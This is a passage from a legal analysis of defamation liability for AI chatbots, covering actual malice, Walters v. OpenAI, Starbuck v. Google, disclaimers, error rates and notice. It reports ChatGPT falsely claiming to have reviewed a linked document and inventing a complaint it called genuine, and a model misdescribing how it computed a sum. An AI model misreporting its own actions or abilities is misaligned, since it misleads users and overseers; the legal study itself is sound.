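By that reasoning, the responsible people at an AI company are those with power over the statements its system produces for the public. They might approve a release, set the confidence threshold for answering, run the output filters, or decide how to handle complaints. The analogy is imperfect because the *Times* employees saw the advertisement before it ran, whereas a release manager approves a system that will produce millions of sentences nobody has read. The manager can still have serious doubts about a particular statement if the system has already produced it and is likely to do so again.

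The timing of the person's knowledge also matters, because a chatbot makes a statement anew each time someone asks the question. A manager who learns on Monday that the accusation against Pruitt is false can be reckless about the answer the chatbot gives on Tuesday, but not about the one it gave the previous Sunday.

Judge Adams considered the requirement in *Starbuck*, where Google's lawyers had received notices about false outputs. She found little case law on how the requirement applies to an AI system. She would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for the outputs, especially since creating and managing such tools is "certainly a team effort." Her reasoning means that more employees' states of mind might count. But Starbuck must still eventually prove that the responsible people acted with actual malice, and cannot do so by combining what they separately knew.

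Senator Pruitt's case would depend on how the company shared information and divided authority. He would have a much better claim if the manager had read the engineer's results, or if the support agent could have blocked the answer. His lawyers would need records of release approvals, access rights and messages to find out. If the three employees worked in isolation, he would probably lose, however badly the company was organized.

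Henderson and colleagues see a further obstacle in the difference between general and specific knowledge. In copyright cases they cite, courts required video sites to know of particular infringements, not merely that users were likely to upload some infringing videos. By analogy, a company that knows its model regularly repeats a particular falsehood may be liable, but one that knows only that the model makes things up may not be. A user who repeats the falsehood in good faith may also lack the necessary state of mind, in which case nobody is liable for the harm it did.

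The copyright analogy is imperfect because those cases interpreted a statute about actual knowledge, while the test in *St. Amant* is serious doubt, which a person can have without being certain. Still, the analogy supports the developer's argument that doubts about a class of answers are not doubts about the sentence that harmed the plaintiff.

### The argument that nobody chose the words

Defense lawyers have treated the absence of a human author as a complete defense. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* (2023) lists the argument that hallucinations cannot meet the requirement of actual malice or reckless disregard because they do not result from human choice or agency.

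Although nobody at the company chose the words, people there did choose to release the system and let it answer questions about named individuals. Some copyright decisions have held that software's automatic response to a user is not a deliberate act by the software's owner. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge these decisions but expect courts to treat designing a chatbot to answer prompts as a deliberate act, even if nobody decides how it will answer a particular prompt.

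The law professor Eugene Volokh compares AI companies to bookstores and newsstands in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. Bookstores and newsstands can be liable for a libel they did not write once they know about it. Volokh thinks an AI company should be at least as exposed to liability, because it also built the program that produced the falsehood.

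The comparison works best for a false statement that someone has reported. A bookseller can take a defamatory book off the shelf, and its text will not change. A chatbot may repeat the accusation against Pruitt in new words, or replace the fraud conviction with one for forgery, so the company and the court must decide how similar a new answer has to be for the earlier warning to cover it. Booksellers can also be liable if they have reason to know that a book is defamatory. Reason to know is enough for some claims by private plaintiffs, but a public figure must show that someone actually doubted the statement was true.

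In October 2025, Volokh applied the same view to Starbuck's complaint in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. He wrote that the relevant knowledge or recklessness is that of Google the company, not its AI. His earlier account of how a company comes to know something begins with "someone at the company" becoming aware of it, which suggests that his reference to the company doesn't allow a court to pool employees' knowledge. That account fits the bring-home requirement if that person is responsible for the output.

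The court in *Walters* found no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the output the journalist received would probably be false. This finding concerns what particular people could have known, so different evidence could change it. The court did not accept that a hallucination can never involve malice.

### Objective standards in place of a guilty mind

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should hold the people and companies behind AI programs to objective standards instead of looking for a guilty state of mind. They compare the programs to agents who act for human principals but have no intentions of their own. If liability depended on intention, companies could escape it by using programs in place of people.

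Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, where a claim against a human speaker would require proof of recklessness, a claim over an AI system's statement would require proof only that those who design, maintain and deploy the system failed to take reasonable care. Senator Pruitt would not have to show that anyone doubted the accusation. He could argue that the developer chose its training data carelessly, tested too little, or failed to install filters or update them as problems appeared. Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a defectively designed product and think that a warning would not excuse a careless design. If different companies pretrain, adapt and offer a model, each would owe a duty suited to its role.

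They would keep the ordinary rules, with some adjustments, for people who publish a model's output, because people have intentions. Someone who prompts a model for damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not the claims are true, would have actual malice.

They argue that the law uses subjective tests, which consider a speaker's actual state of mind, so that people will not silence themselves for fear of punishment. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be afraid, but its developer might block answers about politicians out of that fear.

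Ayres and Balkin anticipate the objection that readers have an interest in receiving the output. They reply that the law does not excuse a speaker who defames someone with actual malice just because others wanted to hear the statement. That is true, but it shows only that readers' interests cannot excuse actual malice once a plaintiff proves it. Those interests could still be a reason to require such proof. Volokh argues that readers gain at least as much from AI output as from commercial advertising or foreign propaganda, both of which the First Amendment protects largely for their audience's sake.

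The proposal is appealingly simple and would remove the difficulty of tracing knowledge through a company. But applying it to claims by public figures would require a change in constitutional law. Private plaintiffs already have something close to what Ayres and Balkin want, because they usually have to prove only negligence.

### A chatbot's "admission" about its maker

Starbuck has offered an unusual substitute for the missing human witness. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically, including him. If that were true, he would have evidence that people at Google intended to defame him.

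Google asked Judge Adams to disregard the output, arguing that Starbuck must have obtained it with manipulative prompts. She refused. She reasoned that Google's AI might be able to examine its own programming, might have learned from it that Google had engineered it to defame people like Starbuck, and might have reported this accurately. Assuming the prompts were faulty would have meant drawing an inference in Google's favor. "Sensational as that theory may be," she wrote, she would not discard it before discovery. She added that the court could revisit the admission once the parties knew how it had come about.

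The reaction has focused on how odd the theory is. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, also calls it "sensational" and asks in his subtitle what happens when a chatbot allegedly "rats out" its maker. Volokh had dismissed such admissions as red herrings in his October 2025 post, doubting that they are evidence of anything. His view is compatible with Adams's ruling, which decided only what Starbuck may allege. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion between Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer, describes Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive, and a federal judge might well have found the theory implausible.

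The admission is weak evidence. American courts generally let a plaintiff use an employee's statement about his or her work against the employer, partly because employees tend to know what happens at work. A language model has no comparable access to its maker's decisions. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and those numbers do not include a record of why anyone made a particular choice. The model cannot read its source code or its developers' emails unless someone gives it them. When a user asks why it keeps defaming Starbuck, it produces a likely continuation of that conversation, and a confession of political bias is likely if the user has been suggesting one.

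An experiment by Anthropic researchers shows that a model's description of itself can be wrong even about a simple calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools, which was not how it had computed the answer. A model's claims about its developer's political motives should be even less reliable, because those motives are not inside the model.

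The ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes another Gemini output from Starbuck's own complaint. This output refers to "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck, which describes a defect rather than the plan in the alleged admission. A Google spokesperson responded to the suit by saying that a creative user can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading. Deciding which output to believe requires evidence from outside the chatbot, and that evidence would make the output largely unnecessary.

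An admission could still be useful as a lead. Deployers often give a chatbot hidden written instructions, and a chatbot can sometimes repeat them accurately. If Gemini had an instruction to disparage conservatives, discovery should turn it up, along with the name of whoever wrote it. Starbuck's experts could also ask Gemini the same neutral questions about hundreds of public figures and compare the error rates by political affiliation. A large difference would make deliberate bias more plausible, but it could also come from the training text, so it would not prove what anyone at Google intended.

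### Signs of uncertainty inside the model

A model's internal activity may be better evidence than its description of itself. As a model writes, it produces numbers called activations, which researchers can use to predict whether the text is accurate. If the activations indicated that the accusation against Pruitt was doubtful, he might argue that the developer possessed evidence of doubt.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had language models write long answers and used web searches to identify invented names, dates and citations. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognize the invented details from the models' activations. On Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B, their method scored 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of rating a randomly chosen invented detail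 as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. An established alternative, which generates several answers and checks whether their meanings agree, scored 0.71.

A score of 0.90 does not mean that a flagged statement is 90% likely to be false. Suppose a detector catches 80% of invented details and wrongly flags 15% of real ones, which is roughly what such a score allows. If 100 of 1,000 details are invented, the detector flags 80 of them along with 135 of the 900 real ones, so only 37% of the flagged details are false. Like the 40% error rate, that might support serious doubts but not "probable falsity."

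Internal signals can also miss the errors that matter most to well-known plaintiffs. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude declined questions about people by default, but that signals associated with familiar names suppressed this default. Some hallucinations arose when the model recognized a name but lacked the requested fact. A senator's name is familiar, so the model might show little sign of doubt while inventing a criminal conviction.

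The larger difficulty is legal, because under the bring-home requirement an uncertainty signal that nobody reads does not establish anyone's state of mind, just as the stories in the *Times*'s files did not. Pruitt's expert could rerun the model during discovery and find a strong signal behind the accusation, but this would show what the company could have measured, not what any employee knew. That evidence would be more useful in a negligence case, where Pruitt could argue that a careful company would have installed a detector.

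The signal could prove much more if the company had used it. Suppose the developer runs a detector on every answer, and a manager sees that flagged accusations of crime are false 70% of the time but decides to show them without a warning because refusals annoy users. The manager never saw the sentence about Pruitt, but knew that flagged accusations were probably false and controlled whether users saw them. A court could still require doubts about the individual sentence. But if it accepted doubts about a narrow category, Pruitt could identify the manager as a responsible person who had them, and use the detector's records to show that the accusation against him belonged to that category.

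## Judging what known error rates and warnings prove

Every developer of a language model knows that the model sometimes states falsehoods, and most say so on the screen. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the Georgia court held that this general knowledge does not amount to recklessness. If it did, a public figure could prove fault over any defamatory hallucination without showing that anyone doubted the statement itself. The court left open how much more a company has to know.

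### The conversation behind *Walters v. OpenAI*

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued Robert Ferguson, then Washington State's attorney general, over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl edited the gun-rights news site AmmoLand.com and sat on the foundation's board. He received a press release that linked to the complaint and asked ChatGPT for a summary. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) uses the chat logs and Riehl's testimony to reconstruct what happened next.

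Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. He then started a new chat, gave it only a link to the complaint, and asked for a list of the accusations. His version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, could not open links and replied that it had no access to the internet. Riehl entered the link again with no other text. This time ChatGPT apologized, wrote that it had reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit accusing the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer of embezzlement. Riehl pasted the link a third time and asked, "can you read this." ChatGPT answered yes and identified the accused officer as Mark Walters, a friend of Riehl's who had never held either post.

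ChatGPT then produced passages from the imaginary complaint, along with a case number. Riehl looked up the number and found an unrelated case. When he asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation and the supposed plaintiff, who told him the story was "completely made up." Riehl published nothing about it. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts to see whether ChatGPT would repeat the accusation, and it did not.

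The two sides disagreed about what Riehl had believed. OpenAI argued that he knew at once that the answers were wrong because he had seen the press release and the real complaint. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quoted Riehl's testimony that the statements were "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters." The two accounts are partly compatible, since Riehl knew that the complaint against Ferguson had nothing to do with embezzlement but suspected for a while that ChatGPT had found a second lawsuit. OpenAI acknowledged this testimony in a footnote and replied that no reasonable user would have read the answers that way.

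### The three grounds for judgment

In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds, each sufficient to defeat the claim.

One ground for the ruling was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader could take it to describe actual facts about the plaintiff. ChatGPT had responded to Riehl that it could not open the link, and its training data ended well before the lawsuit began. OpenAI warned in its terms of use that output could be incorrect, and in a line below the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Judge Cason concluded that a reasonable user with Riehl's experience would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. She also found that Riehl himself had not believed it.

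The judge also ruled against Walters on fault. Haynes Boone notes that Walters presented no testimony, documents or expert report to show negligence. OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, wrote in a report that all the major language models could hallucinate, and that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce the problem by training its models on enormous amounts of data and then adjusting them with human feedback. He considered it "nearly impossible" to predict and prevent every such error, and technically infeasible for a developer to monitor the accuracy of answers that a model produces within seconds. Walters did not rebut any of this. Because he had failed to show even negligence, he could not show actual malice. The judge added that Walters had offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing that this output would probably be false.

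The last ground was damages. According to Loeb & Loeb, Walters argued that the law should presume harm because the output accused him of a crime, but the court held that he had rebutted the presumption by admitting he suffered none. He could not recover punitive damages because he had not proved actual malice and had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires first.

### General and specific knowledge

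Walters argued that OpenAI's own admissions showed it was reckless. The company repeatedly told users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth." Walters compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who starts each story by admitting that it may not be true.

Georgia courts describe reckless disregard as awareness of the likelihood that one is circulating false information. Judge Cason read this description narrowly. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts that she required awareness that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false, and that awareness that OpenAI might make a mistake was not enough for actual malice. A broader reading would easily cover OpenAI, because a company that answers millions of questions can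 be certain that some of its answers are false.

A New York University law school clinic that supported neither side had urged a similar distinction. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024) objected that a developer could not release any language model without being at fault. Judge Cason later accepted this objection on negligence. The objection is stronger for recklessness, a more serious kind of fault.

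The two readings can lead to opposite results. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers and 1% of them are false. The developer has published 100,000 falsehoods and can be almost certain that some of them damaged someone's reputation. Yet each answer, taken alone, was 99% likely to be true. If the test in *Garrison*, awareness of "probable falsity," applies to the single answer, the developer's knowledge of the error rate falls far short of it. If the test asked only whether the developer knew that it was publishing falsehoods, the developer would be reckless.

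The law looks at the single answer partly because a defamation plaintiff sues over a particular statement, and recklessness under *St. Amant* depends on whether the defendant doubted the truth of that statement. Judging recklessness by the number of falsehoods would also penalize defendants for publishing more. A smaller chatbot that gave 100,000 answers with a 40% error rate would produce 40,000 falsehoods, fewer than half as many as the first chatbot, even though each of its answers would be 40 times as likely to be false. A large newspaper can be sure that some of the sentences it prints each year are wrong, but that does not make it reckless about every story.

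But looking only at the single answer leaves out the total harm. If one in every thousand of the 100,000 falsehoods defames someone, the chatbot defames 100 people. Each of them could sue separately, and the developer could tell each court that the answer was 99% likely to be true. The test also doesn't account for the cost of prevention, so a developer that could have removed half the errors cheaply is treated the same as one that could not have removed any. The *Safeco* and *SuperValu* tests leave more room for total harm and prevention costs because they depend on whether the risk was justified. But a public figure suing for defamation has to meet the *St. Amant* test.

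### Error rates for narrower kinds of answers

A model's error rate for accusations of crime can be much higher than its overall error rate, as in the 40% example. The more a developer knows about which kinds of answers its model gets wrong, the closer it may come to knowing that a particular answer is probably false.

How often a model guesses when it does not know the answer is part of this evidence. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

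The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate. The rate leaves out every question that Astra answered correctly. Of the remaining questions, Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% and did not guess on the rest. The name makes the figure easy to misread as the share of all Astra's answers that were false.

To estimate what share of a model's answers are false, we also need to know how many questions it answers correctly. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. With a guess rate of 59%, it gives wrong answers to 29.5 of the other 50 on average and declines the rest, so about 37% of its 79.5 answers are false. With a guess rate of 4%, it gives 2 wrong answers on average, so about 4% of its 52 answers are false.

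The table repeats the calculation for harder questions, of which the model answers only 10 in 100 correctly. The guess rates come from Artificial Analysis, but both accuracy levels are invented. A real model might also guess more or less often on harder questions.

| Model | Reported guess rate | Share of given answers that are false if the model gets 50 of 100 right | Share that are false if it gets 10 of 100 right |
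|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 37% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 33% | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 10% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 4% | 26% |

On the easier questions, an answer from any of these models is more likely true than false. On the harder ones, a model that guesses as often as Astra or Opus would give mostly false answers. With a guess rate of 59%, false answers outnumber true ones whenever the model answers fewer than about 37% of the questions correctly. Questions about the criminal records of little-known people could easily be that hard. A developer might know that an accusation against someone like Pruitt was probably false if it had measured its model on such questions, but not if it had seen only the published guess rate.

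Error rates also differed widely by task in older models. Musser and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2023), who found hallucinations in 19.5% of ChatGPT's outputs. They also cite Chelli and colleagues (2024), who found invented references to medical literature in 39.6% of outputs from GPT-3.5 and 91.4% from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. A Google employee who knew Bard's figure would have had good reason to doubt any reference it supplied for a medical review.

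Walters might have had a stronger case if he had looked for a similar pattern. OpenAI knew that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not open links. If the model summarized a linked document that was too recent for its training data, it could do little more than invent the contents. If OpenAI's testers had often seen it do this, they would have known that nearly all answers of this kind were unreliable, including the summary that named Walters. His brief cites no records of testers seeing this, and OpenAI said that he had not even tried to develop evidence of actual malice. Even with such records, he would have had to persuade the court that doubts about the whole category counted as doubts about "the specific challenged output itself."

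A developer can also have reason to expect false statements about particular people. Musser and colleagues describe a computer scientist who in 2022 trained a language model on posts from 4chan, a website known for incendiary claims about public figures such as Hillary Clinton, and used it to write 15,000 posts there. They argue that choosing such training data could support an inference of actual malice toward those public figures if the developer knew that the data contained widespread false and damaging statements about them. This developer could not predict any particular sentence but would have strong reasons to expect falsehoods about Clinton. A complaint that identifies a particular falsehood gives a company even more specific knowledge.

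### What a warning says about the reader

A warning can affect two separate elements of a defamation claim. It may change whether readers take the output as fact, and it may be evidence of what the company knew or how careful it was.

In arguing about how readers understand ChatGPT's output, OpenAI cited cases in which cautious wording had defeated defamation claims. Walters replied that the challenged statements in those cases were themselves opinions, predictions or advice. In one, the defendant had said that an accounting audit "should prove" fraud. In another, a consumer organization had advised caution in dealing with the plaintiff. But ChatGPT stated the accusation against Walters without qualification, and the warning was in a general notice elsewhere on the screen. Walters also cited a Georgia decision, *Smith v. Stewart*, under which even labeling a book a novel does not protect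 its author if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing actual facts about the plaintiff.

Musser and colleagues accepted that warnings matter but wanted the court to weigh them against everything else the user saw. OpenAI had promoted GPT-4 for its "greater accuracy" and publicized its models' scores on standardized tests. ChatGPT's replies also contradicted its own warning. Riehl was first told that it could not read documents, then that it could, and later that the invented complaint was "genuine." He testified that the later replies made him stop believing the first.

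The brief also quotes Eugene Volokh's comparison with a newspaper, which could not avoid liability for calling someone a child molester by printing a front-page warning that it sometimes makes mistakes. This seems right as a general rule. Otherwise a company could defame anyone by adding one line of text, and the person defamed would have no say. *Walters* need not be read as adopting the opposite rule, because Riehl also had the real complaint, knew that Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and had seen ChatGPT invent things before. A homeowner asking about Pruitt would probably have none of these reasons to doubt the answer.

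### What a warning says about the company

Both sides in *Walters* cited the same warnings as evidence on fault. OpenAI argued that the warnings "negate any reasonable inference" of reckless disregard because they show the company took care to tell users that an answer might be false. Walters argued that they show the company knew it was publishing falsehoods.

Both arguments are overstated. A general warning appears under every answer, however likely the answer is to be right, so it does not reveal what the company thought about any particular one. It confirms only that the company knew its system could make mistakes, and Judge Cason found such general knowledge insufficient. For the same reason, the warning is a weak defense when a company does have specific knowledge. If a manager knows that the chatbot is falsely calling Senator Pruitt a convict, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes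 does not change what the manager knows. The warning is more useful to a developer answering a negligence claim, where the question is how much care the developer took.

A more precise warning would be stronger evidence for both sides. If the developer warned users that its chatbot's answers about people's criminal records were often wrong, fewer homeowners would take the accusation against Pruitt as fact. But Pruitt could use the warning to show that somebody at the company knew which kind of answer was often wrong, and could ask why the chatbot was still answering such questions.

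In *Starbuck*, Google argued that its warnings prevented reasonable readers from relying on the output and also negated actual malice. Judge Adams refused to weigh the warnings before the parties had gathered evidence. Starbuck's complaint did not mention them, so Google asked her to take judicial notice of them, which means accepting a fact without proof. She declined because she could not tell what the warnings said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them.

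Judge Adams also found *Walters* a poor guide for other reasons. Delaware law does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement, so Riehl's disbelief would not have mattered there in the same way. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately engineered its AI to defame him and ignored his notices, which goes beyond general knowledge of hallucination. Google cited no case on how a warning affects a claim of intentional falsehood, and it is hard to see why a warning should excuse a deliberate lie. The two rulings do not conflict, since Judge Cason ruled after discovery and Judge Adams before it.

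Google has made a similar argument in a Chicago case that appears to be Keene's. The company told a federal judge in January that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews conveyed facts, given their disclaimers, according to *Google* (2026), a report by the legal news service Mealey's. *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025), also from Mealey's, describes the output at issue as reporting an earlier drug conviction and a current life sentence for multiple murders.

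In Keene's case, the parties disagree about whether a disclaimer even appeared, and the judge's September 2026 ruling did not resolve the question. Google would also find it harder to use the reasoning in *Walters* because the setting is different. Riehl had opened a chatbot, accepted its terms and used it for months. An AI Overview appears at the top of ordinary search results, so a reader may not have chosen to consult an AI system. Google would need to show that such readers noticed the disclaimer and understood that it covered a statement the Overview attributed to Wikipedia.

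### Criticism of the ruling

*OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT's Invented Allegations* reported soon after the decision that Walters's lawyer, John Monroe, was reviewing it. Tedone's July 2026 reassessment of the case, *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, mentioned no appeal. Because it is a trial court decision, it does not bind courts in other states, though they may find it persuasive.

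Goldman considers the lawsuit so weak that it offers only limited lessons, but he points out several worrying implications. If general warnings are enough to prevent liability, almost no one could win a case over a hallucination. The court also judged OpenAI partly by industry practice, which OpenAI largely sets. A developer with fewer resources might struggle to meet that standard even if OpenAI always does.

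He also reads the opinion as implying that steps to reduce hallucinations rule out actual malice. If so, the court treated general evidence inconsistently. It held that knowing about errors in general does not show awareness that a particular answer is false. Likewise, working to reduce errors in general does not show that nobody knew a particular answer was false. A company can make its model more accurate overall and still knowingly leave one falsehood in place. The inconsistency did not affect the result, because Walters had to prove actual malice and offered no evidence about the particular output. It could matter in a case where the plaintiff has such evidence.

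The court's treatment of Riehl's testimony is also open to criticism. On OpenAI's motion for summary judgment, the court had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Walters, and Riehl had testified that he suspected Walters. A jury might have found that Riehl half-believed the accusation until he spoke to Gottlieb. OpenAI could reply that suspecting Walters is different from believing the accusation, and that Riehl kept checking because he did not trust the output. Walters would still have lost on fault and damages.

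Before the ruling in *Walters*, the NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* criticized OpenAI for emphasizing that monitoring answers in real time is impossible. It warned that people could be left without a remedy even when a chatbot repeatedly made the same false accusation and the company knew. *Walters* did not decide such a case, because there was no evidence that ChatGPT had repeated the accusation or that anyone had told OpenAI about it before the lawsuit. OpenAI suggested in a footnote that a public figure could hardly ever prove actual malice over a computer's output, but said the court did not need to decide the point. Gibson Dunn, one of the firms that represented OpenAI, says the court adopted all its arguments, but that should not be taken to include the one in the footnote.

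AEI defends the decision as good policy because it gives developers reasons both to warn users and to reduce errors. The court mentioned both efforts, but its ruling on defamatory meaning did not depend on ChatGPT's accuracy. Because a warning costs far less than a more accurate model, a developer that expected courts to follow only that part of the ruling would have more reason to improve its warnings than its answers.

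Tedone accepts the outcome on the facts but doubts that the decision's assumptions about readers will last. As people come to trust AI systems more, they may take the answers as fact despite the warnings. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* likewise calls the grounds narrow and lists harder cases, including those where users do not know about hallucinations or where a falsehood reaches millions of people. If the plaintiff in such a case also had an expert, the developer's error rates for similar questions, and testimony from the people who had seen those rates, the court would have most of what Walters left out.

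## Judging what a company did after a complaint

Walters lost on fault partly because nobody had told OpenAI about the accusation before the lawsuit. A complaint can give a company *notice*, which is information that its system is making a particular false statement. Notice is the most promising way to prove recklessness over an AI system's output.

Suppose 99% of a chatbot's answers are true, and one answer says that a court convicted Alan Pruitt of fraud. Before anyone complains, the developer has no special reason to doubt this answer. Then Pruitt sends the developer a letter from the court clerk confirming that no such case exists. The chatbot's error rate has not changed, but anyone who reads the letter knows that this answer is almost certainly false. Pruitt no longer has to argue that doubts about a whole category of answers extend to the sentence that harmed him.

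A complaint counts as notice only for answers given after the company receives it, and it has to give the company a reason to believe the statement is false, because people also complain about true statements. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a federal appeals court observed that denials are so common in public disputes that they hardly warn a careful reporter of an error. If Pruitt writes only "This is a lie, take it down," the company learns that he objects but little about whether the statement is false.

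In *Sullivan*, the plaintiff also complained, demanding a retraction that the *Times* did not publish. The Supreme Court held that this was not adequate evidence of actual malice, because the paper had replied that it did not see how the advertisement referred to him and had asked him to explain. The demand also came after the advertisement had run, so the failure to retract was only indirect evidence of what the paper believed when it published. A chatbot can repeat an accusation the day after a complaint. Its developer's inaction is then evidence of what people at the company knew before the chatbot repeated it, which is what the plaintiff has to prove.

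### Starbuck's posts and letters

Robby Starbuck's case against Google is the fullest test of this argument so far. Judge Adams based the history in her July 2026 opinion on Starbuck's complaint, whose allegations remain unproved.

In December 2023, Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a "notorious white supremacist." It would also argue for his execution when asked. On December 13 he posted about the errors on X, tagging Google's corporate accounts, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Jeff Dean, a chief scientist. He asked for a retraction. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee, contacted him that day, and they continued by email.

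Google merged Bard into Gemini on February 8, 2024. Two weeks later Starbuck posted again, this time also tagging Jack Krawczyk, a senior director in Google's AI divisions. Krawczyk then followed Starbuck on X. On February 24 Sonnenberg wrote to Starbuck that she had tried to help without success and had resigned the day before. Starbuck says he also emailed Google engineers directly.

Starbuck wrote to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and its legal department received both letters. He is suing over 22 outputs produced after the second letter, dated from August 14 to October 17. According to these outputs, several women had accused him of sexual assault, he had stalked an ex-wife who does not exist, and he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of these claims is true.

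The claim that Starbuck took part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol appears four times between August 15 and August 27. The accusations of sexual misconduct change from one output to the next. One mentions at least eight women, another a teenager in a youth group, and another women in the music industry. A letter about the riot would clearly cover later statements about the riot, but it is less clear that a letter about one invented victim would cover an accusation involving another.

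### Google's objections to the notice

Google argued that the letters could not support a finding of actual malice because the complaint did not describe their contents. Neither side gave the letters to the court. Google also objected that the letters had gone to lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for its AI, and that Starbuck had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem. The posts on X concerned Bard and statements that are not part of the lawsuit.

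Judge Adams answered these objections by saying that discovery might show that the letters identified the same 22 falsehoods and reached the people responsible for policing the outputs, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. She let the claim proceed because Starbuck might be able to prove all of this. She found no binding decision that required him to notify the responsible people directly or to propose a repair.

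She reasonably declined to rule out the legal department as responsible for the outputs. A company's lawyers often decide whether a complaint has merit and can ask engineers to suppress an output. If Google's lawyers had that authority, they controlled whether the statements continued, much as an editor would. If they could only forward the letters, Starbuck will have to find out who received them next.

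Judge Adams gave the posts on X some weight too, because Bard had become part of Gemini and the two might share a design that produced the falsehoods. She left open whether the posts were strong evidence, and they seem fairly weak. Tagging executives doesn't prove they read a post, although Krawczyk's decision to follow Starbuck suggests he saw at least one. Readers of a 2023 warning about a white supremacist would also have learned little from it about a shooting that Gemini invented in 2025.

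All these conclusions depend on Delaware's lenient pleading standard, and Starbuck has not proved that the letters identified any of the 22 statements. The judge also put off deciding the new legal questions that the case raises (Claims Journal, 2026).

The size of the audience is equally uncertain. The chatbot gave a figure of 2,843,917 users, but language models can invent precise numbers, and chatbots do not normally have access to records of what other users have seen. Google's own logs would be much better evidence.

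Particle News' *Robby Starbuck sues Google alleging AI defamed him with fabricated crimes* reports that Google said most of the examples came from Bard hallucinations it had addressed in 2023. The company also said it could not reproduce many of the prompts in its consumer products, and it pointed out that Gemma, one of the models involved, is an open model separate from the Gemini app. The Bard explanation does not cover the 22 outputs, which all date from 2025. The point about Gemma could matter more, because a fix to the Gemini app would not reach someone running Gemma elsewhere. The opinion calls all the products "Google AI," so discovery will have to establish which one generated each statement.

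When Starbuck filed the suit, Eugene Volokh wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that publishing the statements after executives and lawyers actually knew about them might be enough to show actual malice, provided that the outputs reached people who might have been deceived, and not only people investigating hallucinations they already knew about. Starbuck may find this condition hard to meet. If his own team entered the prompts behind the 22 outputs to see whether Google had fixed the problem, the results are good evidence that the falsehoods continued but poor evidence that they misled anyone.

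### The settlement with Meta

Starbuck had already sued Meta in April 2025 over similar statements by its chatbot, including that he had taken part in the January 6 riot. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologized publicly and acknowledged that the company's first fix had not solved the underlying problem. The two sides settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that the exact terms are secret.

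Because Meta settled with Starbuck, no court decided whether its response to his warnings was reckless. The case raised the question of whether a company is reckless if it tries to correct the problem and fails. *Starbuck v. Google* may not raise that question, because Starbuck accuses Google of doing nothing. The settlement is not evidence that Meta was liable. Companies settle weak claims to avoid legal costs and bad publicity, and Meta may also have wanted good relations with a prominent conservative.

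### Keene's complaints about AI Overviews

The gap between complaint and repetition is longer in James Keene's suit against Google. The most detailed account of the court papers comes from Bot Mutiny, a small news site. It reports that Keene complained on May 27 and May 31, 2025, and again after June 27. Google's AI Overviews had stated that he was serving a life sentence, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. Keene alleges that Google apologized privately and blamed "an unknown error" made by its AI platform.

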